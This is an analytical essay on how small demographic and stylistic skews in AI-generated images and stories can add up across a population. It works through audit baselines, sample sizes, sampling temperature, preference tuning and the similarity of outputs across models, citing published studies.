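# How small biases in AI-generated media add up across a population

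## How many small skews add up

A generative model is a program that learns from a very large collection of existing examples to produce text, images, sound or video on request. A few companies build the most popular ones, so people all over the world get generated words and pictures from the same few models. Any of these models may be slightly skewed. It may show slightly more men among doctors, use a slightly harsher word for a crowd in the street, or repeat the same kind of plot a bit too often. The skew is rarely visible in a single output. If a model shows men in 55% of its pictures of doctors, someone who asks for 20 pictures will get 11 men on average, and chance alone typically moves that count by about two in either direction. Over a million pictures, chance typically moves the share of men by only about 0.05 of a percentage point, while the skew remains 5 points above an even split.

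The worry about shared algorithms predates ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, the group can make worse decisions overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one member alone. Its examples are hiring and lending. Generated media have a somewhat different problem, because a request for "a doctor" usually has no right answer, and the outputs add to the pictures and text that everyone else sees.

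### Skew, baseline, direction and variety

A *skew* is a consistent difference between a model's outputs and a stated *baseline*, the distribution they are compared with. The baseline might be workforce statistics, equal shares, the training data or human-made media, and the choice can determine whether a model has a skew. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses US workforce figures in which about 4% of car mechanics are women. A model that shows women as 4% of mechanics has no skew against the workforce, but a 46-point skew against equal shares.

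For scientists, the choice between those two baselines hardly matters. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people at work with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image models. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists, depending on the version, compared with 48% of the workforce. The shortfall is 30 to 47 percentage points against the workforce and 32 to 49 against an even split.

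A *directional bias* is a skew that moves the average in one direction. Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023) gives the example of choosing whether to call an event a "protest" or a "riot". If a writing tool uses "riot" slightly more often than human reporters do for the same events, it has a directional bias relative to them.

*Narrowing*, which many papers call homogenization, reduces variety without changing the average. A thousand bedtime stories written by a model could match human-written ones in average length and in the proportion of happy endings, yet nearly all be about a small lost animal that finds its way home. A test for directional bias won't detect this. For instance, counting the men and women in a set of portraits won't show that all the women have much the same face.

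The 5-point lean in the examples below is on the mild side of what auditors have found. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images with US labour data across 75 professions. Men's share of the images was about 12 points higher than their share of the workforce in stereotypically male jobs and about 6 points lower in stereotypically female jobs. These skews partly cancel when combined, so if both groups of jobs counted equally, the overall excess of men would be only about 3 points.

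### Why independent errors cancel and shared ones persist

Imagine a thousand illustrators who all draw doctors. Each has a personal tilt, some toward men and some toward women, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 10 points and an average of zero. If the tilts are independent, most of them cancel. The typical tilt left in the pooled pictures is the individual tilt divided by the square root of the number of illustrators:

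10 / √1000 ≈ 0.3 points

If one model with a tilt of 5 points replaces all thousand illustrators, the pool also has a tilt of 5 points. That is about sixteen times its previous tilt, even though the model is half as biased as a typical illustrator. Making more images doesn't reduce the tilt, because they all come from the same model.

This comparison is too kind to the illustrators. Real ones went to similar schools and grew up with the same films, so their tilts are partly shared as well. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* sources have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth only

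n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sources. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand illustrators count as about ten, and the typical leftover tilt is 3.2 points instead of 0.3. So human-made media can easily carry a skew of their own, and the honest question is whether models share their errors more than people do.

On present evidence, different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on reasoning tasks, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main test, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models would never raise this figure above 2.6. The comparison figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three such tests. *Correlated Errors in Large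 Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

Those tests have right answers, and a correlation between errors leaves out any constant lean the models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured both the correlation and the lean, using forecasts by three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in other studies. Some of that 0.77 probably comes from the format, since any two forecasters who hedge near 50% will miss in the same direction every time. All three models were also biased toward "yes", by between 7 and 14 points. Averaging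 their forecasts leaves a bias of about 11 points, so a user who consults all three gets almost no protection from it.

Spiro then looked for the same bias in human forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, after ChatGPT's release, and found no detectable transfer. This result is weak evidence either way, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Metaculus forecasters are more accurate than the models and have little reason to copy them.

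The null result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary users, who may check less. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, built a mathematical model of such users, who weigh the effort of explaining what they want against how well the output fits their taste. People with common tastes accept the *default output*, which is what the AI returns when it has no information about a user's preference. This narrows the outputs, which vary less than users' tastes. A small directional bias matters very little to each user, so few have reason to remove all of it, and some survives even when users push back. Martin told Kellogg Insight that "any AI bias can actually turn into a societal bias." The model assumes rational users, so the size of the effect among real users still has to be measured.

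Skews can partly cancel because models don't all lean the same way. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared how six open image models depict hospital jobs. Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL produced mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev produced mostly women in most roles. If 70% of pictures come from a model with a 5-point tilt toward men and 30% from one with a 5-point tilt toward women, the pool tilts only 2 points toward men. But with only a handful of models, such cancelling is luck, without the guarantee that large numbers provide for independent illustrators.

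The other comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan argue, mainly about hiring, that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate, because the outcomes trace back to one ranking. The same should hold for a popular image model, since fixing it once changes every picture it makes afterward. They also point out that people who use generative AI often need to stand out from competitors, which gives them a reason to move away from the default. That seems right for an advertising agency, but much less so for someone who needs a picture for a slide.

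### Adding up does not enlarge a bias

Most media still include material from other sources, so the next step is to mix the two. If *s* is the fraction of images that come from a model, *m* the percentage of men in those images and *h* the percentage in the rest, then

total = s × m + (1 − s) × h

If a quarter of images come from a model that shows 55% men, and the rest show 50% men, the total is 0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 50 = 51.25% men. The model's 5-point skew shifts the total by 1.25 points, which is the skew multiplied by the model's share of images. The total can't exceed 55%, because a weighted average always lies between the values being averaged. With more images, the percentage stays the same but the count grows, so a 1.25-point shift means 12,500 extra pictures of men in a million images and 12.5 million in a billion.

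Share times skew gives the change in the mix only if the skew is measured against the media being displaced. Suppose the human-made pictures show 60% men. Adding the same model's pictures at the same share lowers the overall proportion of men to 58.75%. The model is still biased toward men relative to an equal split, but it has moved the mix closer to balance.

A shift larger than the mixing formula allows must have some other cause as well. The model may exaggerate a skew in its training data, which is called *bias amplification*. For example, 60% of the doctors in its training pictures might be men, but 80% of the doctors in its output. (Gupta and Brown use the term for a gap between a model's output and workforce figures, which doesn't show whether the model exaggerated a skew in its training data.) Selection can also increase a skew. If people repost pictures of men 1.2 times as often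 as pictures of women, a set with 55% men produces reposts with 59.5% men. Audiences may change what they expect and then make or request more of the same. Developers may also train later models on the outputs of earlier ones, with an effect that depends heavily on how much human-made data they keep.

### Small shifts and the extremes

Even without any of those mechanisms, a small change in an average can greatly change how often rare cases occur. Suppose someone scores news reports by how hostile their wording is toward protesters, and the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 2.3% of reports score more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the whole curve shifts up by 0.2 standard deviations, which few readers would notice in any single report, 3.6% exceed the same threshold, an increase of more than half. Beyond three standard deviations, the share nearly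 doubles, though it starts out tiny.

Narrowing the spread makes unusual cases rarer at both ends. If the spread shrinks by 10% and the mean stays the same, the share of cases more than two of the original standard deviations from the mean falls from 4.6% to 2.6%, a drop of about 42%. Beyond three standard deviations, the drop is 68%.

The two changes can also offset each other at one end of the distribution. If the mean rises by 0.2 and the spread falls by 10%, the share of very hostile reports stays at 2.3%, but the share of very sympathetic ones drops from 2.3% to 0.7%. Someone who monitored only the very hostile reports would miss the change.

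In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose proposed that the many people at small or moderate risk may account for more disease than the few at high risk, an argument that *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* applies to mental health. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) tested whether a population's average tracks its share of extreme cases, using data from 52 populations in 32 countries. The correlation was 0.97 for drinking, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for salt in the diet. The study compared populations at one time and looked only at bodies and diets, so it supports the statistical pattern but does not show that the same pattern holds for media.

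The size of the effect depends on the shape of the curve. In a distribution with fatter tails, such as the double exponential, the same 0.2 shift raises the share above any high threshold by about a third, compared with more than half for the bell curve at two standard deviations. A yes-or-no trait, such as whether a picture shows a man, has no tail. Mixing also dilutes the effect. If only a quarter of the reports come from the shifted curve, the share above the line rises from 2.3% to 2.6%.

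### The quantities to estimate

Multiplying three quantities gives a first estimate of how far a model's skew shifts what people encounter, before any ranking or recommendation changes the mix. The first is the size of the skew against a stated baseline. The second is *pass-through*, the fraction of the skew that survives users' prompting, choosing and editing. The third is the *share of exposure*, the fraction of what people see, read or hear that is AI-generated, which can differ a lot from the *share of production*, the fraction of all items made or posted that is AI-generated. The audience effect is how far the resulting shift alters what people believe or make. Retraining can feed the result back into the next model's skew, creating a *feedback loop*.

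## Choosing a baseline and measuring a model's skew

Researchers measure a model's skew with an audit, in which they choose a baseline, write prompts, generate many outputs, classify what each one shows, and report the result with a margin of error. A shortcut at any of these steps can create or hide a skew of several points. An error of that size matters a lot if 55% of the doctors a model draws are men, but hardly at all if every pilot it draws is a man.

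### What to compare the outputs with

A model can show too many men against one baseline and too few against another. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated pictures showed men. This is 19 percentage points above an even split and 5 points above the 64% in search-engine images. But men make up 73% of ophthalmologists in the United States and 71% in Canada, so the pictures show slightly too few men compared with the profession.

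The right baseline depends on the question. A baseline of equal shares requires no data and works for prompts like "a person", which have no matching workforce. Workforce figures show whether pictures match the people who do a job, though usually in one country only. Training data show whether the model has changed the proportions it learned from. To estimate how generated media change what people see, researchers need to compare them with the human-made media they displace, such as image search results.

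Few audits use human-made media as a baseline. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared images from two early models, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, with US labour figures and Google image results from 2020. For the five jobs they use as examples, the generated images were more lopsided than the search results. DALL-E 2 showed almost no women among CEOs or computer programmers. Search results are also slightly skewed. In an earlier audit that Naik and Nushi cite, a job in which 50% of workers were women would have about 45% women in its image results.

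Workforce figures also depend on how narrowly the job is defined. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found that 43.3% of the adult critical care doctors in Midjourney 6.0's images were non-White, close to the 45.6% in the US workforce. For children's critical care, the share in the images was 53.0%, which is 16.5 points above the workforce figure of 36.5%. Gupta and Brown use a figure of 48% for the share of US scientists who are women, but that combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%), and a prompt for "a scientist" doesn't specify the field.

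### When a model seems to exaggerate its training data

Training data are the hardest baseline to use properly, and most companies keep theirs secret. Stable Diffusion's early versions are an exception, because they learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 pictures for each of 62 jobs with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then collected training pictures whose captions named the same jobs, and measured how much further from 50% the generated pictures were:

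amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

The average was 12.6 points, which looks like a model that strongly exaggerates what it learned.

Most of that came from a mismatch between prompts and captions. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions gave the gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A prompt for just "a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, which mostly accompany pictures of men.

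When Seshadri and colleagues dropped the captions that stated gender, the average amplification fell to 8.7 points. Keeping only the captions worded most like the prompts reduced it to 6.8, and doing both reduced it to 4.4. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts, and only 0.7 points remained. That last figure somewhat understates the amplification, since many captions specify gender. Among captions that don't, the amplification was 2.1 points.

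Their engineers show how much the choice matters. The workforce figure in this table is the one from Gupta and Brown.

| Baseline | Women among engineers | A model that shows 10% women has |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too few |
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | 15 points too few |
| US workforce | 16% | 6 points too few |
| Training pictures whose captions don't state gender | 10% | no skew |

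The finding in the bottom row is relevant to where the skew comes from, but it doesn't change an estimate of what people see. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets a woman in one picture out of ten.

### What users say they want

Which proportions users would prefer is a separate question. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) tested this in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, a preregistered study (one whose plan is filed in advance) of 719 US adults. Participants first estimated the share of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (apparently the teachers), thieves and terrorists. Nine unrelated questions disguised the study's purpose. Each participant then saw one of these groups in 11 generated pictures of ten people, ranging from no women to all women, and judged which mix was appropriate.

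Participants' choices stayed close to their estimates. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average choice and the average estimate did not differ detectably. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, the choices were somewhat closer to an even split than the estimates, with the largest shift, about 14 points, for CEOs. Women and men gave similar answers. Only 5% of responses favoured an even split where the participant believed the group was uneven, 12% favoured a majority of the less common sex, and 14% favoured ten out of ten of the more common sex.

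However, participants were matching their own perception of reality, which underestimated the gender imbalance. They thought 82% of firefighters were men and 76% of nurses were women, while the US workforce figures in Gupta and Brown are 92% and 87%. A model that reproduced the workforce exactly would therefore look more skewed than these users wanted. Richter and colleagues also point out that a preference doesn't determine what is fair, and they tested only gender, in one country.

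### Prompts that resemble real use

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse the measured skew. In a study by Seshadri and colleagues, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts would report a clear skew, but its direction would depend on the prompt.

An auditor who wants to measure bias in a model's stories also has to have the model write stories. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Yet every model tested in the study, including a version of Opus, produced stereotypes when it wrote stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which scores on standard bias tests had no significant correlation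 with bias in longer texts such as bedtime stories.

Ideally, the prompts would be a random sample of what people type, so that common requests count for more. The job audits described here give every job the same weight, though users surely ask for doctors more often than florists. Their prompts also contain less detail than many real ones. The audits measure the default output, before any pass-through.

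People also prompt models in different languages, which can change the measured skew. *BAFIS* (2026) used English and German prompts for pictures of people at work. With one type of German prompt, two of the models, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, produced over 80% male faces, but the overall gender skew was stronger in English.

### How many outputs an audit needs

For a share near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is

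1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of outputs. A margin of plus or minus 2 points requires an *n* of about 2,400. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs, so plus or minus 1 point requires about 9,600. A hundred outputs give a margin of 9.8 points.

Even 2,400 outputs would detect a true skew of 2 points only about half the time, because whenever the estimate is a little low, its confidence interval includes 50%. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 4,900 outputs, and that covers only one question about one model. An audit of 20 jobs would need 48,000 pictures per model to estimate the skew for each job to within 2 points.

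Ordinary audits are much smaller, so they can miss a small skew and report none. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, 40.7% of the adult critical-care doctors generated by Stable Diffusion 3.0 were non-White, nearly 5 points below the share in the actual workforce. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), so the model may have no skew there, or one as large as that of a model whose doctors are 55% male.

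The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, which they aren't if many of them share a prompt. Gupta and Brown asked for each job in five ways and measured how much the share of men varied between phrasings. The standard deviation averaged 9.6 points in the oldest version of Stable Diffusion they tested and 13.3 in the newest. With only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 9 points. Subtracting that variance from the newest version's leaves a real spread of roughly 10 points between phrasings. Five phrasings are a small sample of the ways people ask for a picture of a nurse. With that spread, the margin for a job stays near plus or minus 9 points however many pictures each phrasing gets, so an auditor who wants a narrower margin needs more phrasings.

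### Classifying the outputs

Next, a person or a program has to label each output. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program that labels faces as men or women. One of them checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with the program on 48. A check that small is compatible with an error rate from about 1% to 13%.

Errors matter most when they run in one direction. Suppose a program mistakes 8% of women for men and never makes the opposite mistake. On a balanced set, its overall error rate is 4%, the same as in that hand check, and it reports 54% men. More pictures would make the wrong answer look more precise. Errors of this kind could easily explain an excess of 4 points, though Gupta and Brown seem right to argue that they can't plausibly explain an excess of 26.

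One partial remedy is to run the same program on the baseline, so that the program's constant errors cancel. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, an audit of 27 image generators. Their prompts never mentioned looks, but programs that score attractiveness rated the faces from 24 of the 27 generators above photographs of real people. The programs also scored White faces above Black ones, which could have been the programs' own bias. Under one of the two main programs, this gap was 0.23 standard deviations on real photographs and 0.61 on generated faces. Under the other, it was 0.38 and 0.74. The programs' bias can therefore explain only part of the gap on generated faces.

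Program scores and human ratings can differ even on whether a skew is growing or shrinking. Between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, the generated faces' lead in attractiveness over real photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the programs' scores, but rose from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in human ratings. An auditor who had only the programs would have concluded that the skew was shrinking. Alvero and colleagues rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces.

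### Skews in generated pictures

Many of the skews in published audits are large. In an early example, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten jobs and compared them with US labour statistics. All of the flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers were labelled as women. A sample of 100 is large enough for this result, since 100 out of 100 rules out a true share below about 96%. The labels are a weaker point, because they came from CLIP, a model that is a component of Stable Diffusion.

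Gupta and Brown's audit is larger and covers four versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose ten jobs they class as historically male and ten they class as historically female, and made 100 pictures of each job with each version. Men appeared in 76.4% of the 8,000 pictures. Using equal shares or the real workforce as the baseline makes little difference to the overall skew, because women's average share across the 20 jobs is almost exactly half. Even for the historically female jobs, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. About 82% of US social workers are women, but only 22% of version 2.1's pictures of social workers showed women.

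Newer versions were not steadily better:

| Version | Men in the pictures | Shortfall of women against the workforce | Average distance of each job from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 29.1 points |

Version 3 Medium has the lowest share of men and comes closest to the workforce, but it does no better than version 1.5 in the last column. It generated more women as teachers and social workers, but the men's share of pilots rose to 98%, from 80–88% in the earlier versions. The overall share of men alone would not show that increase.

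The study has two other weaknesses besides its small hand check. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women in the US) or a maid (89%), and Gupta and Brown use a blended figure of 46%. The models' pictures of cleaners showed 8–20% women, so the shortfall is at least 9 percentage points against janitors and as much as 81 against maids. Also, the 95% interval they give for the overall share of men, 75.1% to 78.7%, isn't centred on 76.4% and is about twice as wide as it would be for 8,000 independent pictures.

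They also compared Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, but on only 20 pictures for each of five jobs, with a single phrasing. They report 68.5% men for GPT-image-1 and 84.5% for Stable Diffusion, though GPT-image-1's results for the five jobs average 70%. The margins of error are about 20 points on most of these jobs, so the comparison only weakly suggests that GPT-image-1 was less skewed.

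Larger audits of commercial models also find big skews, which can differ in direction between models. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 1,600 pictures with each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people in each model's pictures looked white. Gemini skewed towards women and GPT Image towards men. Pooling the pictures would therefore bring the gender mix closer to even but leave the racial skew in place.

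For *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two doctors assessed 4,400 pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff from DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Gemini. Men made up an average of 68.5% of the staff shown, and up to 90% in leadership roles. By contrast, DALL-E 3 was evenly balanced between men and women in *BAFIS*, while Midjourney v6.1 leaned strongly male. Alvero and colleagues audited newer systems, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, but their prompts specified each person's sex, so the results can't show how often these systems draw men by default.

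### Skews in generated stories

Stories can have large skews as well. Finkley, Li and Walsh (*Neutrality Bites*, 2026) had six language models continue a story that begins with a talking animal announcing a trip, for example to the river. They varied the animal and the destination, collected 23,800 stories, and used the pronouns to tell whether each animal was male or female. Their human baseline was an experiment by The Pudding (2025), a data journalism site, in which about 1,300 people continued nearly the same story.

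| Main character | Six models | Six models, river stories only | People (river stories only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 40.6% | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| Female | 2.2% | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| Neutral or no pronoun | 57.2% | 65.6% | 46.7% |

The models made the animal male about as often as people did, and less often in the river stories, but they wrote far fewer female characters. When the models gave the animal a gender, it was male 95% of the time, compared with 75% for people. Finkley and colleagues conclude that neutral wording can make a skew worse while appearing to remove it. They say the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but this compares all the models' stories with only the human stories about the river. For river stories alone, the ratio is just under five.

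OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65% of its stories, while OLMo 3, an open model, did so in 12%. The people aren't an ideal baseline, since they were readers of The Pudding who had volunteered for a chance to win merchandise. Published books are another possible baseline. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 300 popular children's books in which cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female, whereas in The Pudding's experiment every animal was more likely to be male.

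*StereoTales* is a far larger study, with about 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to fill in the rest. Le Jeune and colleagues looked for traits that occurred together unusually often. They found 1,580 such pairs, most of them harmless, such as old people being retired. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated about 15% of the pairs as harmful stereotypes.

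Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs. A quarter of these pairs appeared in at least half of the models, and 12 models linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance. About half of the harmful pairs a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so an audit in English alone would miss many of them.

The baseline is the model's own average, so the test can't detect a skew that is the same in every story, whatever the character's traits. A pair of traits counted only if one made the other at least twice as common as usual, which excludes small skews by design. A shift from 50% to 55%, for example, multiplies a share by only 1.1.

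Many large skews are on record, so we can't assume that a particular one is small without measuring it. Muthukumarana and colleagues measured a small one by having 16 models write bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, with the storyteller and country held the same. They kept 62,873 stories. Those for sons used 8.5% more words about agency (action and achievement) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and connection). The 95% interval for the agency figure is about 7.8% to 9.3%. In a 200-word story, these differences amount to roughly half a word more about agency and two-thirds of a word less about communion, too little for a parent to notice.

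For all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between the two kinds of words tilted toward agency for sons, though for one model the tilt was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the tilt depends on which words one counts. Words for high assertiveness were 18.9% more common in the stories for sons, and words for high sociability were 14.4% less common.

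## Why models favour the typical, and why different models do so alike

The usual ways of tuning a model and picking its outputs favour whatever is already common, so a mild majority in the training data can become a strong one in the outputs. Most developers use similar methods on similar data, so their models often favour the same things.

### How sampling and guidance sharpen a majority

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the pick. At a temperature of 1 the model uses them as it learned them, and at lower temperatures the likely tokens become likelier still. With two options, a share of *p* becomes

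p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)

where *g* is 1 divided by the temperature.

| Learned share | g = 2 (temperature 0.5) | g = 5 (temperature 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

The rule is simpler in odds. A 60% majority has odds of 1.5 to 1. Squaring them gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and raising them to the fifth power gives 7.6 to 1, or 88%. An even split stays even, so sharpening can only enlarge an existing skew.

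With more than two options, one can come to dominate without starting with a majority. Suppose a model has learned nine plots for a bedtime story, with the lost animal at 20% and the other eight at 10% each. At g = 5, four in five of its stories are about a lost animal.

The same operation also narrows the spread of outputs. If the lengths of a model's stories follow a bell curve, raising every probability to the power *g* leaves the average length unchanged and divides the spread by √g. A 10% narrowing, which removed 42% of the unusual cases in the earlier example, requires a *g* of only 1.23.

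The formula is exact only when a single token determines the outcome, such as the choice between "he" and "she". Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. A common setting, top-p of 0.9, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. If "he" has a probability of 92% and "she" 8%, "she" never appears.

Image models have another control, called guidance, which sets how closely a picture follows the prompt. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) gives the default strength for Stable Diffusion XL as 7.5. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. If the prompt asks for a doctor, this roughly favours whatever distinguishes doctors from people in general. Suppose half the people in the training pictures are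 men, but 60% of the doctors are. A picture of a man is then 1.5 times as likely to show a doctor as a picture of a woman. Guidance raises that ratio to the power 7.5, which gives odds of about 21 to 1, or 95% men. If 60% of all the people were men, men would be no more likely than women to be doctors, and guidance would leave the share at 60%.

Real guidance doesn't follow this formula closely, and 95% is probably far too high. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with training captions that left gender out, they measured only 2.1 points of amplification.

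### Tuning on human ratings

Developers train a base language model to predict text, then tune it to act as an assistant, usually on example answers and then on people's choices between pairs of answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that training on these choices concentrates a model's outputs on typical answers because people prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias.

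They treat a rater's score as the answer's true quality plus α × log(*p*), where *p* is the answer's probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Tuning aims for high scores but also applies a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best compromise multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β). Among answers of equal quality, the familiarity part of the score turns that factor into p^(α/β), so the new probability is proportional to

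p × p^(α/β) = p^(1 + α/β)

This is the sharpening formula again, with g = 1 + α/β. If many jokes about coffee are equally good, the model keeps choosing the most familiar one.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Going from one standard deviation below average in relative familiarity to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

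The bias seems real, but these estimates don't show that it is strong enough to cause the narrowing. They use an answer's average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, a common setting, an α of 0.57 gives a *g* of 6.7 for a one-token answer, which would turn a 60% majority into 94%. For a 100-token answer, the same α gives a *g* of only about 1.06. Typicality bias could therefore explain repetitive one-word answers, but it probably explains repetitive stories only in combination with other causes.

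The narrowing itself is easier to demonstrate. *Verbalized Sampling* measured it in Tulu 3, an open family of models that includes a version from each stage of tuning. The paper scored the variety of each version's answers as 100% minus the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. The score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after tuning on preferences. But the same tuned model scored about 15% when the prompt asked for several answers along with their probabilities, so much of the variety was still there.

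Later work supports the general finding but differs on which stage of tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which tuning on example answers preserved variety and tuning on preferences reduced it, whereas in Tulu 3 both stages reduced it. After tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in Liu's test, TruthfulQA, produced answers that all meant the same thing. Those questions have right answers, so some of the agreement is welcome.

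Asking a model to choose at random is a cleaner test, because the correct amount of variety is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked tuned models to choose evenly among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases, one option was more than a million times as likely as another. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely.

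Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and dataset, some models' outputs vary more than the human data they should match. Models also increasingly do the rating, which could reinforce the preference for familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) is mildly reassuring because it found that tuning made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed how much it favoured predictable writing when judging other texts.

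### Whether several models cancel each other's skews

If each model favoured something different, a public that used many models would still get plenty of variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in this way, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as one for a social media page's motto. They collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models and reported 25 models in detail. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so low-temperature sampling can't explain the results. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical.

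In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the US, both began iPhone case descriptions with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

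Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and often a length, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So between a third and a half of that 61% could appear even if no two answers shared an idea, but this doesn't explain the rest.

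Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Among 2,150 answers from 43 of the older models, 90.2% did. This example favours Jiang and colleagues, since time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. It also lacks a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps most would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

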